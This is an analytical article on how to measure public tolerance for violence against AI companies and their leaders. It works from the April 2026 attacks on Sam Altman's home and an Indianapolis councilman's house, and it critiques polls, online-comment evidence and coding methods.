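# Measuring public tolerance for violence against AI companies and their leaders

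## Deciding what to measure

Public tolerance for violence is the extent to which people excuse violent acts, approve of them or would join in. Researchers study it mostly through surveys, and most of their work concerns political violence in the United States, such as attacks on politicians and public officials. Two attacks in April 2026 made the subject relevant to artificial intelligence. Someone shot at the home of a city councilman who had supported a data center, and four days later someone threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Some people cheered the attacks online, pollsters published worrying figures, and commentators took the cheering and the polls as a sign that much of the public supported the attackers. It is hard to tell whether the commentators were right or badly wrong, because nobody has said what counts as support.

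### The attacks of April 2026

Councilman Ron Gibson woke after midnight on 6 April to find that someone had fired 13 rounds into his house in Indianapolis. A note under the doormat read "No Data Centers". The note suggests a motive, but a court must decide who fired and why.

The attack on Altman's home is much better documented, mostly by the people prosecuting it. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) swore that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owns, at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and no injuries were reported. At about 5 a.m., according to the complaint, he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices,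 a jug of kerosene and a document, apparently his own, that listed names and addresses of people who seemed to be AI executives, board members and investors. In it he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that a man who urges others to kill must lead by example. Another part discussed "our impending extinction" through AI.

All of that is alleged, and an agent seeking an arrest warrant has to show only probable cause, a far lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. One federal count is attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). The other is possession of an unregistered firearm, a term that in federal law includes a firebomb. State prosecutors brought eight more charges, two of them for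 attempted murder, and Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May.

Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* gives the fullest account of his bail hearing. Judge Kenneth Wine kept him in jail after finding clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public, which is a finding about risk, not guilt. Wine also allowed that the suspect may be seriously mentally ill. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (8 July 2026) reports that the defense was saying he had been in acute psychosis at the time. He had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which means treatment in place of prosecution, but his lawyers were not pursuing it. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, where a judge decides only whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial.

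It was also unclear whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that investigators were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, though such a call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

The legal detail matters for measurement because respondents judge the event as they understand it. A pollster who asks about "the man who tried to murder Sam Altman" states as fact something the defendant denies and prosecutors have to prove. Some respondents will accept that description and judge an attempted murder, while others will judge what they see as a sick young man scorching a gate, so their answers won't be comparable.

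### Seven things people run together

Suppose a pollster asks people how they feel about the firebombing, and a tenth of them don't condemn it. These people may have very little in common. The table shows what each kind of person might say and why that person might go no further.

| Attitude or behavior | What the person might say | Why the next row need not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of AI firms | "These companies get rich by wrecking things I care about." | She finds the attacker baffling. |
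| Understanding the anger | "If I believed AI would kill my children, I'd be furious too." | The news of the fire horrified him. |
| Pleasure at the attack | "I laughed when I saw the burning gate." | She thinks the attack was wrong and is a little ashamed of the laugh. |
| Justification | "Given what they are building, it was morally right." | He wishes it had not happened, because it will discredit everyone who criticizes AI. |
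| Support for the act | "I hope more people do this." | She would never go near a firebomb herself. |
| Willingness | "I would do it myself." | He has said so for years and has never done anything about it. |
| Action | "I threw it." | |

Altman distinguished between disliking him and attacking him. Hours after the attack on his home, he posted a photograph of his husband and child, hoping it would dissuade the next attacker "no matter what they think about me", as quoted in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

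OPB also carried a statement from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI said Moreno-Gama had no role in the group but had joined its forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier. He posted about 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, though the group said one had been flagged as "ambiguous". Reading them beforehand would have shown that he belonged to a forum for AI's critics, but not that he was willing to hurt anybody. Likewise, the other members' fear of AI, however strong, is not evidence that they would excuse a firebombing.

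The psychosis defense raises a further distinction between excusing a person and justifying an act. Someone who excuses the attacker thinks the attack was wrong but that he was not fully to blame, while someone who justifies the attack thinks it was not wrong. According to ABC7 San Francisco, Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters that he "needs care and not to be caged". That is a plea for an excuse, or at least for mercy, and a respondent could agree with it and still think the firebombing was terrible. At the bail hearing, Ward's colleague Nuha Abusamra asked whether the court would treat the case the same way if the alleged victim were an ordinary member of the public. The prosecutor called the suggestion of preferential treatment offensive and untrue. Many people might agree with Abusamra because they believe the law generally favors the rich. A survey item about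 whether the charges are too harsh would include all of them, and it would be a mistake to count them as tolerating violence.

Justification and support are more closely related, but a person can hold either view without the other. Someone may think an attack is morally justified but oppose it on tactical grounds. Someone else may want more attacks because they are exciting or might frighten investors, without having a firm view on whether they are morally justified. "Support" is therefore a poor word for a headline when the survey item measured justification.

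The rows are ordered for convenience, and attackers do not necessarily move through them one at a time. A hired arsonist need not dislike anyone, and if the defense is right about the psychosis, the accused man's state of mind that night may not fit any row very well. So the number of people in one row cannot simply be scaled down to estimate the number in the next.

### How much opposition is lawful

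Dislike is probably the most common of these attitudes, and pollsters have measured it far more often than the others. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while about one in ten were more excited than concerned. In another Pew report that year, roughly six in ten adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The energy news outlet Heatmap found in 2025 that 44 percent of Americans would welcome a data center near their home. All of these figures predate the April attacks, so they can't reflect a reaction to the violence.

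Distrust of AI companies is too common to be a usable sign of tolerance for violence. It would flag six in ten adults, or more than 150 million people. These people write to their councils, attend zoning hearings, or do nothing. It would also flag more than half of the AI experts Pew surveyed, who had little confidence in the companies.

A little arithmetic makes the gap plain. Write D for the share of adults who distrust AI companies, and suppose for simplicity that only distrustful people ever justify an attack. Then

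share who justify an attack = D × (share of the distrustful who justify it)

A poll about trust measures only D, so a researcher who wants to learn about violence has to ask about it directly. With D at 60 percent, the share of people who justify the attack is 0.6 percent if one distrustful person in a hundred justifies it, and 12 percent if one in five does. That share also need not rise when D does. People who become distrustful later may well be milder than those who were angry from the start, in which case the proportion of distrustful people who justify the attack falls as D rises.

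### Writing down the target quantity

Before asking any questions, the researcher should write down the target quantity, which is the exact share the survey is meant to estimate. Its definition should specify the population, the attitude, the act, the victim and the period. If any of these is missing, two pollsters can report very different numbers and both be right.

- The justification share: of all adults living in the United States in the first half of March 2027, the percentage who say that throwing a firebomb at the home of an AI company's chief executive in April 2026 was justified.
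- The willingness share: of the same adults in the same two weeks, the percentage who say that they would themselves take part in throwing a firebomb at the home of an AI company's chief executive within the next twelve months.

The dates are only examples, but some dates are necessary. Opinion in the week after an attack, while it is still in the news, may differ from opinion a year later. If a figure is reported without dates, readers may mistake a passing mood for a lasting attitude.

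The choice of population matters just as much. "US adults" includes people who have never heard of Sam Altman as well as people who argue about AI online every day. A figure for men under 30, or for residents of a county with a planned data center, may be useful, but it doesn't measure tolerance among US adults as a whole. A researcher also has to decide how to count people who answer "don't know". If 40 of 1,000 participants say "justified" and 200 say they don't know, the share who say "justified" is 4 percent of all participants or 5 percent of those with an opinion. The definitions above begin with "of all adults", so the undecided stay in the denominator and the share is 4 percent.

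Both definitions deliberately use the same act, because the two shares can't be compared otherwise. If a pollster asked whether vandalizing an office is justified and whether respondents would be willing to kill, the gap between the shares would partly reflect the difference between approving of an act and being willing to do it, and partly the difference in severity between vandalism and killing, and the pollster couldn't separate the two.

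The justification share measures attitudes toward an attack that has already happened. Respondents may know that the fire hurt nobody, which makes the attack easier to approve of than a hypothetical one whose outcome is unknown. A researcher who wants to measure attitudes toward future attacks should define a separate share for "would be justified" and should not assume that it equals the share for "was justified".

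A definition of willingness should state the conditions under which a person would act, as well as the period. "I would do it" and "I would do it if everything else had failed and extinction were a month away" both express willingness, but the second commits the speaker to almost nothing today. The definition above includes no such condition. Both shares measure what people say, which may differ from what they believe and certainly differs from what they will do.

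### Damage to property and harm to people

The two sides in the Altman case describe the same throw as different kinds of act, a disagreement that is useful for anyone designing a survey. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins called it "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life", according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). For the defense, Ward called it "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The charges differ in a similar way, since the federal counts concern property and the device while the state counts include attempted murder.

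If two lawyers who know the file can disagree that far, survey respondents will too. Asked about "the attack on Altman's home," one respondent might picture a blackened gate and judge it as vandalism, while another pictures a family asleep behind the gate and judges it as attempted murder. Because they are judging different acts, their yes answers should not be added together.

Combining different acts in one measure can badly mislead readers, as an invented example shows. Suppose 12 percent of adults would justify wrecking equipment at an empty data center site, and 2 percent would justify killing an executive. The share who would justify at least one of these acts must then be between 12 and 14 percent, depending on how far the two groups overlap. A headline that one American in eight condones violence against the AI industry would be defensible, even though at least five in six of the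 people counted would not justify the killing.

So a study needs at least two figures, one for damage to property with nobody present and one for deliberate harm to a person. Setting fire to an occupied house fits neither, because the person who throws the bottle may intend only damage and still kill someone. Judge Wine said the accused man's throw was extraordinary "no matter how incompetently" he did it, and a poor aim likewise does not turn an attack on a home into vandalism. A sensible study would add a third figure for acts that endanger life, and mention the occupants in the question. This figure would also cover acts like firing bullets into Gibson's house.

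Gibson's case also needs a separate figure because of who the victim is. Gibson is an elected official who supported a building project, so an attack on him is political violence in the ordinary sense. Altman runs a private company. The accused man also allegedly threatened everyone inside OpenAI's headquarters, including security staff, who make no decisions about AI. We have no reason to expect the public to feel the same about all of these people, and "people linked to AI" is too vague a category for a single percentage.

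### Who answers, and how far the number can be off

No survey reaches all US adults, so researchers estimate the target quantity from a sample. Most online surveys draw their sample from one of two kinds of panel. People sign themselves up for an opt-in panel, usually for small payments. This kind of panel is cheap and fast, but nobody knows how likely any given American was to end up in it. For a probability panel, the polling organization invites people chosen at random from the whole population, typically by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. Pew recruits its panel this way. Many of those invited decline, so a probability panel doesn't represent the country perfectly either, but people can't sign themselves up to earn money.

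Pollsters then weight the answers. If young men make up a smaller part of the sample than of the population, each young man's answer counts for more. Weighting can fix an imbalance in age or education, but not a difference that the weights leave out, such as any tendency among people who take surveys for pay to give provocative answers.

The margin of error describes how far a result is likely to stray from the truth merely because the researcher asked a random sample and not everyone. For a simple random sample of n people and a share p, the usual 95 percent margin is

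1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error for a share of 50 percent is about 3.1 percentage points, which is the figure news reports tend to print for the whole poll. For a share of 3 percent, the margin is only about 1.1 points, but that is more than a third of the share itself, so the estimate is less precise relative to its size. The true share could easily be anywhere from 1.9 to 4.1 percent, or between roughly 5 million and 11 million adults.

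Willingness to take part is likely to be rarer still. If 5 people in 1,000 say that they would take part, the estimate is half a percent, and the margin-of-error formula begins to be unreliable. An exact calculation gives a range from about 0.2 to 1.2 percent, so the upper end is six or seven times the lower. Measuring change over time is even harder. Each poll would need about 2,600 respondents for a rise from 3 to 4 percent to just exceed the margin of error on the difference, and weighting would increase that number.

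The formula also assumes random selection. Pollsters who use opt-in panels often print a margin of error anyway, which requires the further assumption that, after weighting, the people who signed up resemble those who never would. That assumption may be close enough to true for a question about which party someone votes for. It is much riskier for an attitude that perhaps one adult in fifty holds, because a small surplus of unusual or careless respondents could double the estimate without changing the printed margin.

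## Judging online celebrations

After the attacks of April 2026, commentators drew conclusions about the public from online comments. Someone who reads the comments under a news post doesn't know how many people saw the post and wrote nothing, or whether forty comments came from forty people. Even a poll that uses a cheap opt-in panel records how many people answered the question.

### What people posted, and who picked the examples

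The comments that alarmed people most came from Instagram and TikTok. *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house* (Roytburg, 2026) quoted several, including "Finally some good news on my feed" and "Based do it again" ("based" is slang for admirably bold). Roytburg wrote that comments under every post about the attacks "generally run in one direction", but gave no number of posts or comments, no rule for choosing the quotations, and no commenter's age. The headline refers to a generational divide, but Roytburg seems to have inferred that the commenters were young from the platforms they used.

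Duffy quoted posts from X and Reddit in the CNN story *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* and wrote that the cheering came from "some corners of the internet". One X user called the accused man and Luigi Mangione, who is accused of shooting a health insurance executive in 2024, "heroes". Several others called the attack "justified". Roytburg and Duffy looked at different platforms, so both could be right, but readers can't check either account.

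Heatmap's *How Worried Should Data Center Developers Be About Violence?* described reactions to the shooting at Councilman Gibson's house in a Facebook group named "Say NO to Data Centers". Most comments endorsed the shooting, and the top one, which began "Good", had almost 640 likes. The reporter also quoted some of the replies that drew the most engagement on his own X post. This approach gives a reasonable picture of what a visitor sees first, but it is poor evidence of what people in Indianapolis think, because everyone in the group had chosen to join a campaign against data centers. Clara Broekaert, who studies extremism for a nonprofit research group, told the reporter that most people posting about data centers are merely negative.

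The Soufan Center, her employer, also gave a milder reading than Roytburg's. Its *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) described the supportive messages after the Altman attack as "limited but notable" and far fewer than after the 2024 killing, though it gave no figures either.

Some writers have treated commenters in online threads as representative of the country. The blogger thezvi, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, called one Instagram comment section "The Public, as in the general public" because it was far removed from the circles that worry about AI safety. That distance is good evidence that the cheering wasn't confined to people who fear extinction, but the commenters still aren't a representative sample of the public. thezvi also wrote that the commenters were encouraging what became a second attack, although the same post includes OpenAI's statement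 that the second incident, in which police arrested two people after gunfire, had no connection to Altman.

The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* used surveys to support its account of the mood on Instagram. In one, 73 percent of experts but only 23 percent of the public were positive about AI's long-term effect on jobs. Another found that the share of Gen Z who felt angry about AI had risen from 22 to 31 percent. Neither figure measures attitudes toward violence, so neither can confirm what the commenters seemed to think about a firebomb. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) used selected cases to make a more modest argument, that anti-technology content may lead to violence. Selected cases can show how that might happen, but not how many people are moving toward violence.

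### The killing of Brian Thompson

Several commentators, including thezvi and The Soufan Center, compared the Altman comments with the reaction to the death of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare. A gunman shot Thompson outside a Manhattan hotel on 4 December 2024, and police arrested Mangione five days later. Later that month, the Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies how extreme ideas spread online, published a brief on the reaction, *Killing with Applause* (Finkelstein, Jussim and colleagues, 2024). The brief argued that mainstream platforms had developed a "permission structure" for murder, a set of shared justifications that make a forbidden act seem acceptable.

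The brief reports that people posted "Free Luigi" more than 47,000 times in 48 hours, and that those posts drew over 793,000 engagements, such as likes and replies. Posts with explicit calls to violence drew 18 million impressions. An impression is one display of a post on a screen, so 18 million might mean 18 million people looking once or a million people looking 18 times, and some of those people were appalled by what they saw. Finkelstein and colleagues used a language model to work out what proportion of posts called for violence, but the brief gives neither that proportion nor the number of posts they sampled.

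X carried over 1.15 million posts about Mangione on 9 December alone, so at most about 4 percent of X posts about him in those two days can have contained the slogan "Free Luigi". Some people may have praised the killer in other words, and some may have used the slogan because they thought Mangione was innocent, without approving of the murder. The same brief reports popular theories that police had planted the evidence.

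The institute also surveyed 1,021 US residents from a commercial online panel, who rated the killing on a seven-point scale from "not at all justified" to "completely justified". Finkelstein and colleagues counted every answer above the lowest point as "at least somewhat justified", which produced the brief's best-known figure, 44 percent. That figure combines people who chose the second-lowest point with people who chose the highest, and the brief's tables don't separate them.

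A plainer mistake in the summary is the claim that 78 percent of those who justify the murder are aged 18 to 27. In the table at the back, 78.8 percent is the share of the 151 respondents in that age group who gave at least some justification. Multiplying each age group's size by its rate gives about 446 people who did so, of whom 119, or 27 percent, were under 28. Repeating the 78 percent figure makes the killing's sympathizers seem mostly young, much as the headline about a generational divide did in the Altman case.

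### From an opinion to a visible comment

Comments can misrepresent the views of the people who see a post, even if every comment is sincere and no bots or moderators have affected the thread. Suppose 100,000 people see a post about an attack and 3 percent of them approve of the attack. If 2 percent of those who approve say so in a comment, and 0.2 percent of everyone else posts some other kind of comment, the thread will have 60 approving comments and 194 others. A reader who assumes the comments represent the audience would then put approval at about 24 percent, eight times the true figure.

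The rule behind the example is simplest in odds, the number of approvers for each person who doesn't approve:

odds in the thread = r × odds among viewers

Here r is the approvers' rate of commenting divided by everyone else's. In the example r is 10, which turns odds of 3 to 97 into odds of 60 to 194. Readers can't determine r from a thread, so the same 24 percent could come from very different audiences.

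| How often approvers comment, compared with everyone else | Share of viewers who approve |
|---|---|
| Half as often | 38% |
| Equally often | 24% |
| 10 times as often | 3% |
| 30 times as often | 1% |

If people who approve of the violence keep quiet because they fear for their jobs, the thread understates approval. Comments can overstate or understate approval, so showing that they are unreliable doesn't show that approval is rare.

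Heavy social media users make up a disproportionate share of the audience for online posts. In the institute's survey, 23 percent of the lightest quarter of social media users gave the Thompson killing some justification, against 64 percent of the heaviest quarter. Finkelstein and colleagues took this as a sign that social media fosters such attitudes. Age may explain part of the difference, but the brief is inconsistent on this. Its main text says age no longer mattered in better-controlled models, while a model in the appendix lists it as a significant predictor. Whatever the cause, the difference affects who sees posts. If the four quarters average 0.7, 2.1, 4.1 and 7 hours a day, people who gave some justification would account for 54 percent of the time spent on social media but only 44 percent of users, even before considering who chooses to post.

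The step with the best evidence is who chooses to reply. For *The Distorting Prism of Social Media*, Kim, Guess and colleagues (2021) collected almost 6.5 million Facebook comments on 11,305 posts by news outlets in October 2018. They then showed some of the same posts to a sample of 2,200 adults built to resemble the national population, and asked everyone to write a comment, including those who said they normally wouldn't. A program scored each comment's toxicity from 0 to 1 by predicting the proportion of readers who would find it rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away. The real comments averaged 0.330, which was 77 percent higher than the 0.186 average for the comments people were asked to write.

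Frequent commenters were also more interested in politics, more partisan and more polarized than people who never comment. However, their comments in the survey task were only slightly more toxic than those of others, which suggests that the gap comes partly from the live setting and partly from the kind of person who takes part. The study makes it likely that r is above 1 for hostile comments in general, but because it measured rudeness rather than approval of violence, it can't give the value of r for people who approve of firebombing a house.

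A few accounts also write a great deal. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) asked Americans what proportion of active Reddit accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months. The average guess was a little over 40 percent, and the real figure was 3.1 percent. Those accounts wrote a third of everything on the site, toxic or not, which is close to the 38 percent that people guessed in the first of the three studies.

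The 3.1 percent depends on a strict definition, under which nine in ten readers would call the comment severely toxic. When Lee and colleagues lowered the threshold to five in ten, the share rose to 33.1 percent of accounts. So a tiny minority writes the worst of the hostile material online, but not all of it. A researcher counting celebrations will also have to choose whether to count only explicit endorsements or to include every nasty joke.

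Platforms then rank the comments, which determines which ones people read. Kim and colleagues found that likes on Facebook comments rose with toxicity up to a score of about 0.53 and fell beyond it, so fairly inflammatory comments got the most likes. If likes made an approving comment three times as likely as any other to appear near the top, approving comments would rise from 24 to 48 percent of the visible comments in the invented thread.

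The top comments also influence later ones. Kim and colleagues randomly showed some survey respondents the two most-liked comments before asking them to write their own. When those two were extremely toxic, the average toxicity of respondents' comments rose from 0.21 to 0.33, but their willingness to comment did not measurably change. Because some commenters match the tone they find, a thread of 254 comments does not represent 254 independent opinions.

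Moderation, by contrast, lowers the share of approving comments, but unevenly. Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues note in *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* that platforms limit what people may post but also rely on users to report harmful content. The same comment may therefore survive in a sympathetic group and be removed from a hostile one. If moderators deleted half of the approving comments in the invented thread, the approving share would drop to 13 percent. Some people also hold back to avoid a ban. Duffy reports that the man accused of attacking Altman's home had asked on the forum of Stop AI, a protest group, whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told that it would. Discord banned him after the attack for "off-platform behavior", according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail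 at Sam Altman* (2026), so an account's disappearance doesn't prove that its owner had posted anything violent.

Bots and repeat posters make the number of comments larger than the number of people commenting. A script that posts 20 cheers would raise the invented thread's figure from 24 to 29 percent. Neither Roytburg nor Duffy reported checking for automated accounts, and a count of posts, such as the 47,000 for "Free Luigi," doesn't show how many accounts wrote them.

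### Jokes, irony and anger at the victim

Even without these distortions, somebody would have to decide what each comment means. PJ Media's *The Pitchforks Are Digital* (2026) quotes an Instagram user who wrote "Please nobody throw another Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house" and then pointed out how easy the pictured house would be to find. Taken literally, the comment is a plea against violence, but most people would read it as tacit approval of the attack, and some as an invitation to another. Another user asked, "Is the Molotov cocktail okay?" That user showed contempt for Altman without saying whether anyone should have thrown it.

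The other quoted comments also need careful reading. "He's not scared enough", in Roytburg's article, is hostile to the victim, but it is unclear whether it endorses the fire. One of the X users in Heatmap's article promised to vote not guilty on a jury, which is a statement about punishment. The Reddit comment Duffy quotes predicted that attacks like this one "will be much more common" if the push for AI continues. That prediction doesn't by itself show support, since extremism researchers make similar ones.

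Many comments contain no usable opinion. *TikTok, Do Your Thing* (2025) studied reactions to a social surveillance trend on TikTok, a subject unrelated to violence. Of the 1,901 top comments it examined, 36 percent had no codable reaction and consisted of spam, stray emojis, tags and unrelated jokes. Supportive comments made up 46.5 percent of the whole set but 73 percent of the comments with a codable reaction, and either figure could be reported truthfully.

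Unlike the journalists, Chang (2026) drew a random sample in a study of political violence, *Institutional Floors and Partisan Lenses*. The sample contained 2,000 public Facebook and Instagram posts from the weeks around the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled 65.2 percent of them as condemning the killing, 4.2 percent as justifying it, 3.0 percent as ambivalent and 27.6 percent as unclear. These results are far from the one-sided comments the journalists described. However, the study concerns a different victim, and it sampled posts, which may differ from the replies beneath them.

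The labels are also shaky. Chang coded 100 of the Kirk posts by hand and agreed with the model on the moral judgment in half of them. Some agreement happens by luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which removes it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Here it was 0.15, and chance alone would have produced about 41 percent agreement. By the usual convention this kappa is slight, though Chang calls it fair. The human coder tended to label posts "unclear" where the model labeled them "condemn", so the 65.2 percent share for condemnation is probably too high. The 4.2 percent share for justification could be too high or too low. If every unclear post were a justification, that share would be 31.8 percent, which is hardly plausible, but the labels don't rule it out.

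GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model by the standards of late 2026, and a current one may well do better. But even a stronger model can't recover an intention the writer left out of the text, and two careful people may disagree about what the same hint means.

Even fairly accurate coding can overcount rare categories. If 80 of 2,000 posts (4 percent) really justify an attack, a coder who catches 80 percent of those and mislabels 3 percent of the rest will report 64 real justifications and 58 false ones, or 6.1 percent of all posts. Nearly half of the posts counted as justifications would be jokes or complaints that the coder misread.

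### Starting from people

To estimate a share of people, a researcher first needs to draw a random sample of adults, or of a platform's users if the estimate concerns them, so that the denominator is fixed before anybody comments. The researcher asks them whether the attack was justified, then asks permission to link their answers to their accounts, including a record of which posts they saw. Some will refuse to link their accounts, and people with violent posts to hide may refuse more often. Since those who refuse have already answered the survey, the researcher can at least check whether their answers differ from those of people who agree.

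Linked accounts would let researchers measure r instead of guessing it. They would also show how few approving comments a large sample produces. At the rates in the invented example, 10,000 linked users who all saw the post would include 300 approvers and yield six approving comments. Collecting 50 such comments would take more than 80,000 users. A realistic study would have to pool many events, or recruit extra people who comment often and give them less weight in the analysis. Researchers would need only the survey answers to estimate the share of adults who approve.

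Kim and colleagues' method is a cheaper compromise. Researchers would show a random sample of people the post about the firebombing and ask all of them to write a comment. Their responses would approximate the thread that would have formed if everyone had commented. But people writing for a researcher have no audience to impress or likes to win, so their comments could be milder or cruder than what they would post online.

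The study also needs a comparison event, coded in the same way. Chang's model labeled 1.5 percent of posts as justifying the 2020 murder of the French teacher Samuel Paty and 8.1 percent as justifying the 2026 killing of Quentin Deranque, a French far-right activist. Beside these figures, the 4.2 percent for Kirk looks less exceptional, although the model's labels matched the human coder's even less often on the French posts about Paty. The Thompson killing is a poor comparison for the Altman attack if the study counts posts. Thompson died and the suspect was at large for five days, whereas the firebomb hurt nobody and police made an arrest within hours, so the murder was bound to generate more posts of every kind. Comparing the share of approving posts would remove some of that difference.

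The researcher should publish the coding rules with examples. The rules should have separate labels for pleasure, justification, support for further attacks, hostility to the victim, and mere prediction, as well as an "unclear" label. At least two people should code the same posts without seeing each other's labels. The report should give their agreement for each label, because overall agreement can be high even when agreement on a rare but important label is close to chance.

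### Sudden changes and explicit threats

Online material is more useful for questions that aren't about a population share, such as whether something has changed. *Triggered* (2026), a study of how events affect extremist groups online, compares activity after violent events with what would have been expected without them. On the white supremacist forum Stormfront, it found significant jumps after 9 of 36 events. The largest followed a shooting in Oakland in May 2020, when the number of posters rose by 41.0 percent and posts per poster by 27.6 percent. Together those increases imply about 80 percent more posts, so anyone counting only posts would have thought the number of posters had grown about twice as much as it had. The shooting came four days after the murder of George Floyd, so these figures may overstate the shooting's effect.

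An analyst could watch anti-AI groups in the same way if the records go back far enough to show what a normal week looks like. The Network Contagion Research Institute used a cruder version of this method when it reported that use of the hashtag #EatTheRich was up nearly 300 percent on its monthly average. That figure doesn't distinguish between new people joining in and existing users posting more.

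The other good use of online comments is finding explicit threats, because a threat against a named councilman is worth finding whether it is one comment in ten or one in a million. Moonshot's *Online Threats, Real World Violence in the United States* draws on continuous monitoring of more than 30 mainstream and fringe platforms. The Soufan Center found that the most common threat in its material was sabotage of data centers. Broekaert reads the social media pages of individual county commissioners while a local project is in dispute. What monitors find depends heavily on where they look. The accused man's messages on PauseAI's server contained no explicit call to violence, but according to Duffy he had talked about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" online with the hosts of a podcast.

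## Reading the polls already published

No published poll seems to have asked Americans whether violence against AI companies or their leaders is justified. Pollsters often ask about AI, but their questions concern lawful opinions. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A month later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported the results of another large poll.

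One possible exception is the *MPSA 2026 Omnibus Survey* (2026), a long survey that the polling firm Verasight ran from 13 to 18 May 2026, about a month after the attack on Altman's home. It contains a question headed "Justified Political Violence" and, in a different part of the questionnaire, one headed "Local Data Center Response". The data center question may offer sabotage or threats among its answers, so it needs checking before anyone claims that no pollster has asked about the subject.

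So people who cite "the polls" on attacks against AI targets are borrowing from polls about politicians, an insurance executive, or Elon Musk.

### Musk, Trump and a Tesla dealership

The Network Contagion Research Institute, which also produced the 44 percent figure for the Thompson killing, published the Musk survey in April 2025 with Rutgers University's Social Perception Lab. The Christian Post's *'Assassination Culture'* reports that, of all 1,264 adults surveyed, 31.6 percent considered the murder of Musk at least somewhat justified, and 38.5 percent said the same about the murder of Donald Trump. In the same survey, 39.8 percent found destroying a Tesla dealership in protest at least somewhat acceptable. The institute's researchers gave matching figures in whole percentages in an article for City Journal.

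Musk also ran an AI company, xAI, at the time, so he is the closest to an AI executive of anyone in these polls. But respondents were probably not thinking about AI. As The Christian Post notes, he and Trump were facing anger over their efforts to shrink the federal government. Someone who resented those cuts may have no feelings about an AI executive such as Sam Altman.

The institute balanced the sample to match census data on race, gender, age and education, according to the Irish news site Gript. Fox News describes the survey as "non-probability based", which means the institute did not select people at random.

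The main problem, as in the Thompson survey, is how the answers were counted. The Sentinel's *'Assassination Culture' report shows troubling trend on the left* explains that respondents answered on a scale from 1 (completely unjustified) to 7 (completely justified), and that the institute counted every answer from 2 to 7 as at least some justification. The Blaze's *Leftists normalizing 'assassination culture'* reports that more than 4 percent called Musk's murder completely justified, and nearly 6 percent said so of Trump's. About 400 people were counted as giving Musk's murder some justification, and perhaps 50 or 60 of them chose 7.

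The other 340 or so could be almost anywhere in between. Suppose 1,000 people answer, 316 of them choose something above 1, and 40 of those choose 7. If 240 people choose 2, 3 or 4 and 36 choose 5 or 6, then 7.6 percent of the sample is on the "justified" side of the midpoint. If 40 people choose 2, 3 or 4 and 236 choose 5 or 6, the figure is 27.6 percent. Both invented samples would produce the same headline and the same share choosing 7.

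The meaning of a 2 also depends on the label at the bottom of the scale, which press accounts report differently. Draeger (2025), in *Polls Show Rising Number of Americans Justify Political Violence*, describes a 1 as "not at all justified". On that scale, a 2 plausibly means "very slightly justified". If the label was "completely unjustified", as The Sentinel reports, then 4 is the neutral point and a 2 means roughly "very, but not completely, unjustified". Describing that answer as "at least somewhat justified" would reverse its meaning.

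Press accounts also disagree about some results. The Sentinel gives 28 percent for Trump, which looks like a typo for 38. Among respondents left of center (those who called themselves far left, liberal or slightly liberal), most outlets report 55 percent for Trump and 48 percent for Musk. The Sentinel reports these figures but also gives 56 and 50.2. The differences may come from weighted and unweighted data, or from different versions of the report, and are too small to matter. *Who's To Blame For The Left's 'Assassination Culture'?* (Issues & Insights, 2025) makes a worse error. It says "nearly half, 48.6%, say murdering Elon Musk would be justified" right after a sentence about "many Americans", but 48.6 percent is the left-of-center figure. The whole-sample figure is 17 points lower, and neither figure is the share who simply said "justified".

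The institute argued that these attitudes form a "tightly connected belief system". Its evidence is a set of correlations, which run from 0 for no straight-line relationship to 1 for a perfect one (or −1 if one answer falls as the other rises). Justifying Musk's murder correlated at 0.69 with justifying Trump's and at 0.59 with accepting the destruction of a dealership. Those correlations are strong, but the way people answer surveys can also produce them. Some people habitually avoid the ends of a scale and mark 2 or 3 on every item, and careless respondents may add to the effect. The evidence about the social network Bluesky, which the institute singled out as an amplifier of extremism, is much weaker. Using Bluesky correlated at 0.22 with justifying Musk's murder and at 0.12 with justifying Trump's. Bluesky use therefore accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the Musk answers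 (0.22 squared), and the correlation can't show whether the site leads people to these views or attracts people who already hold them.

### The later wave

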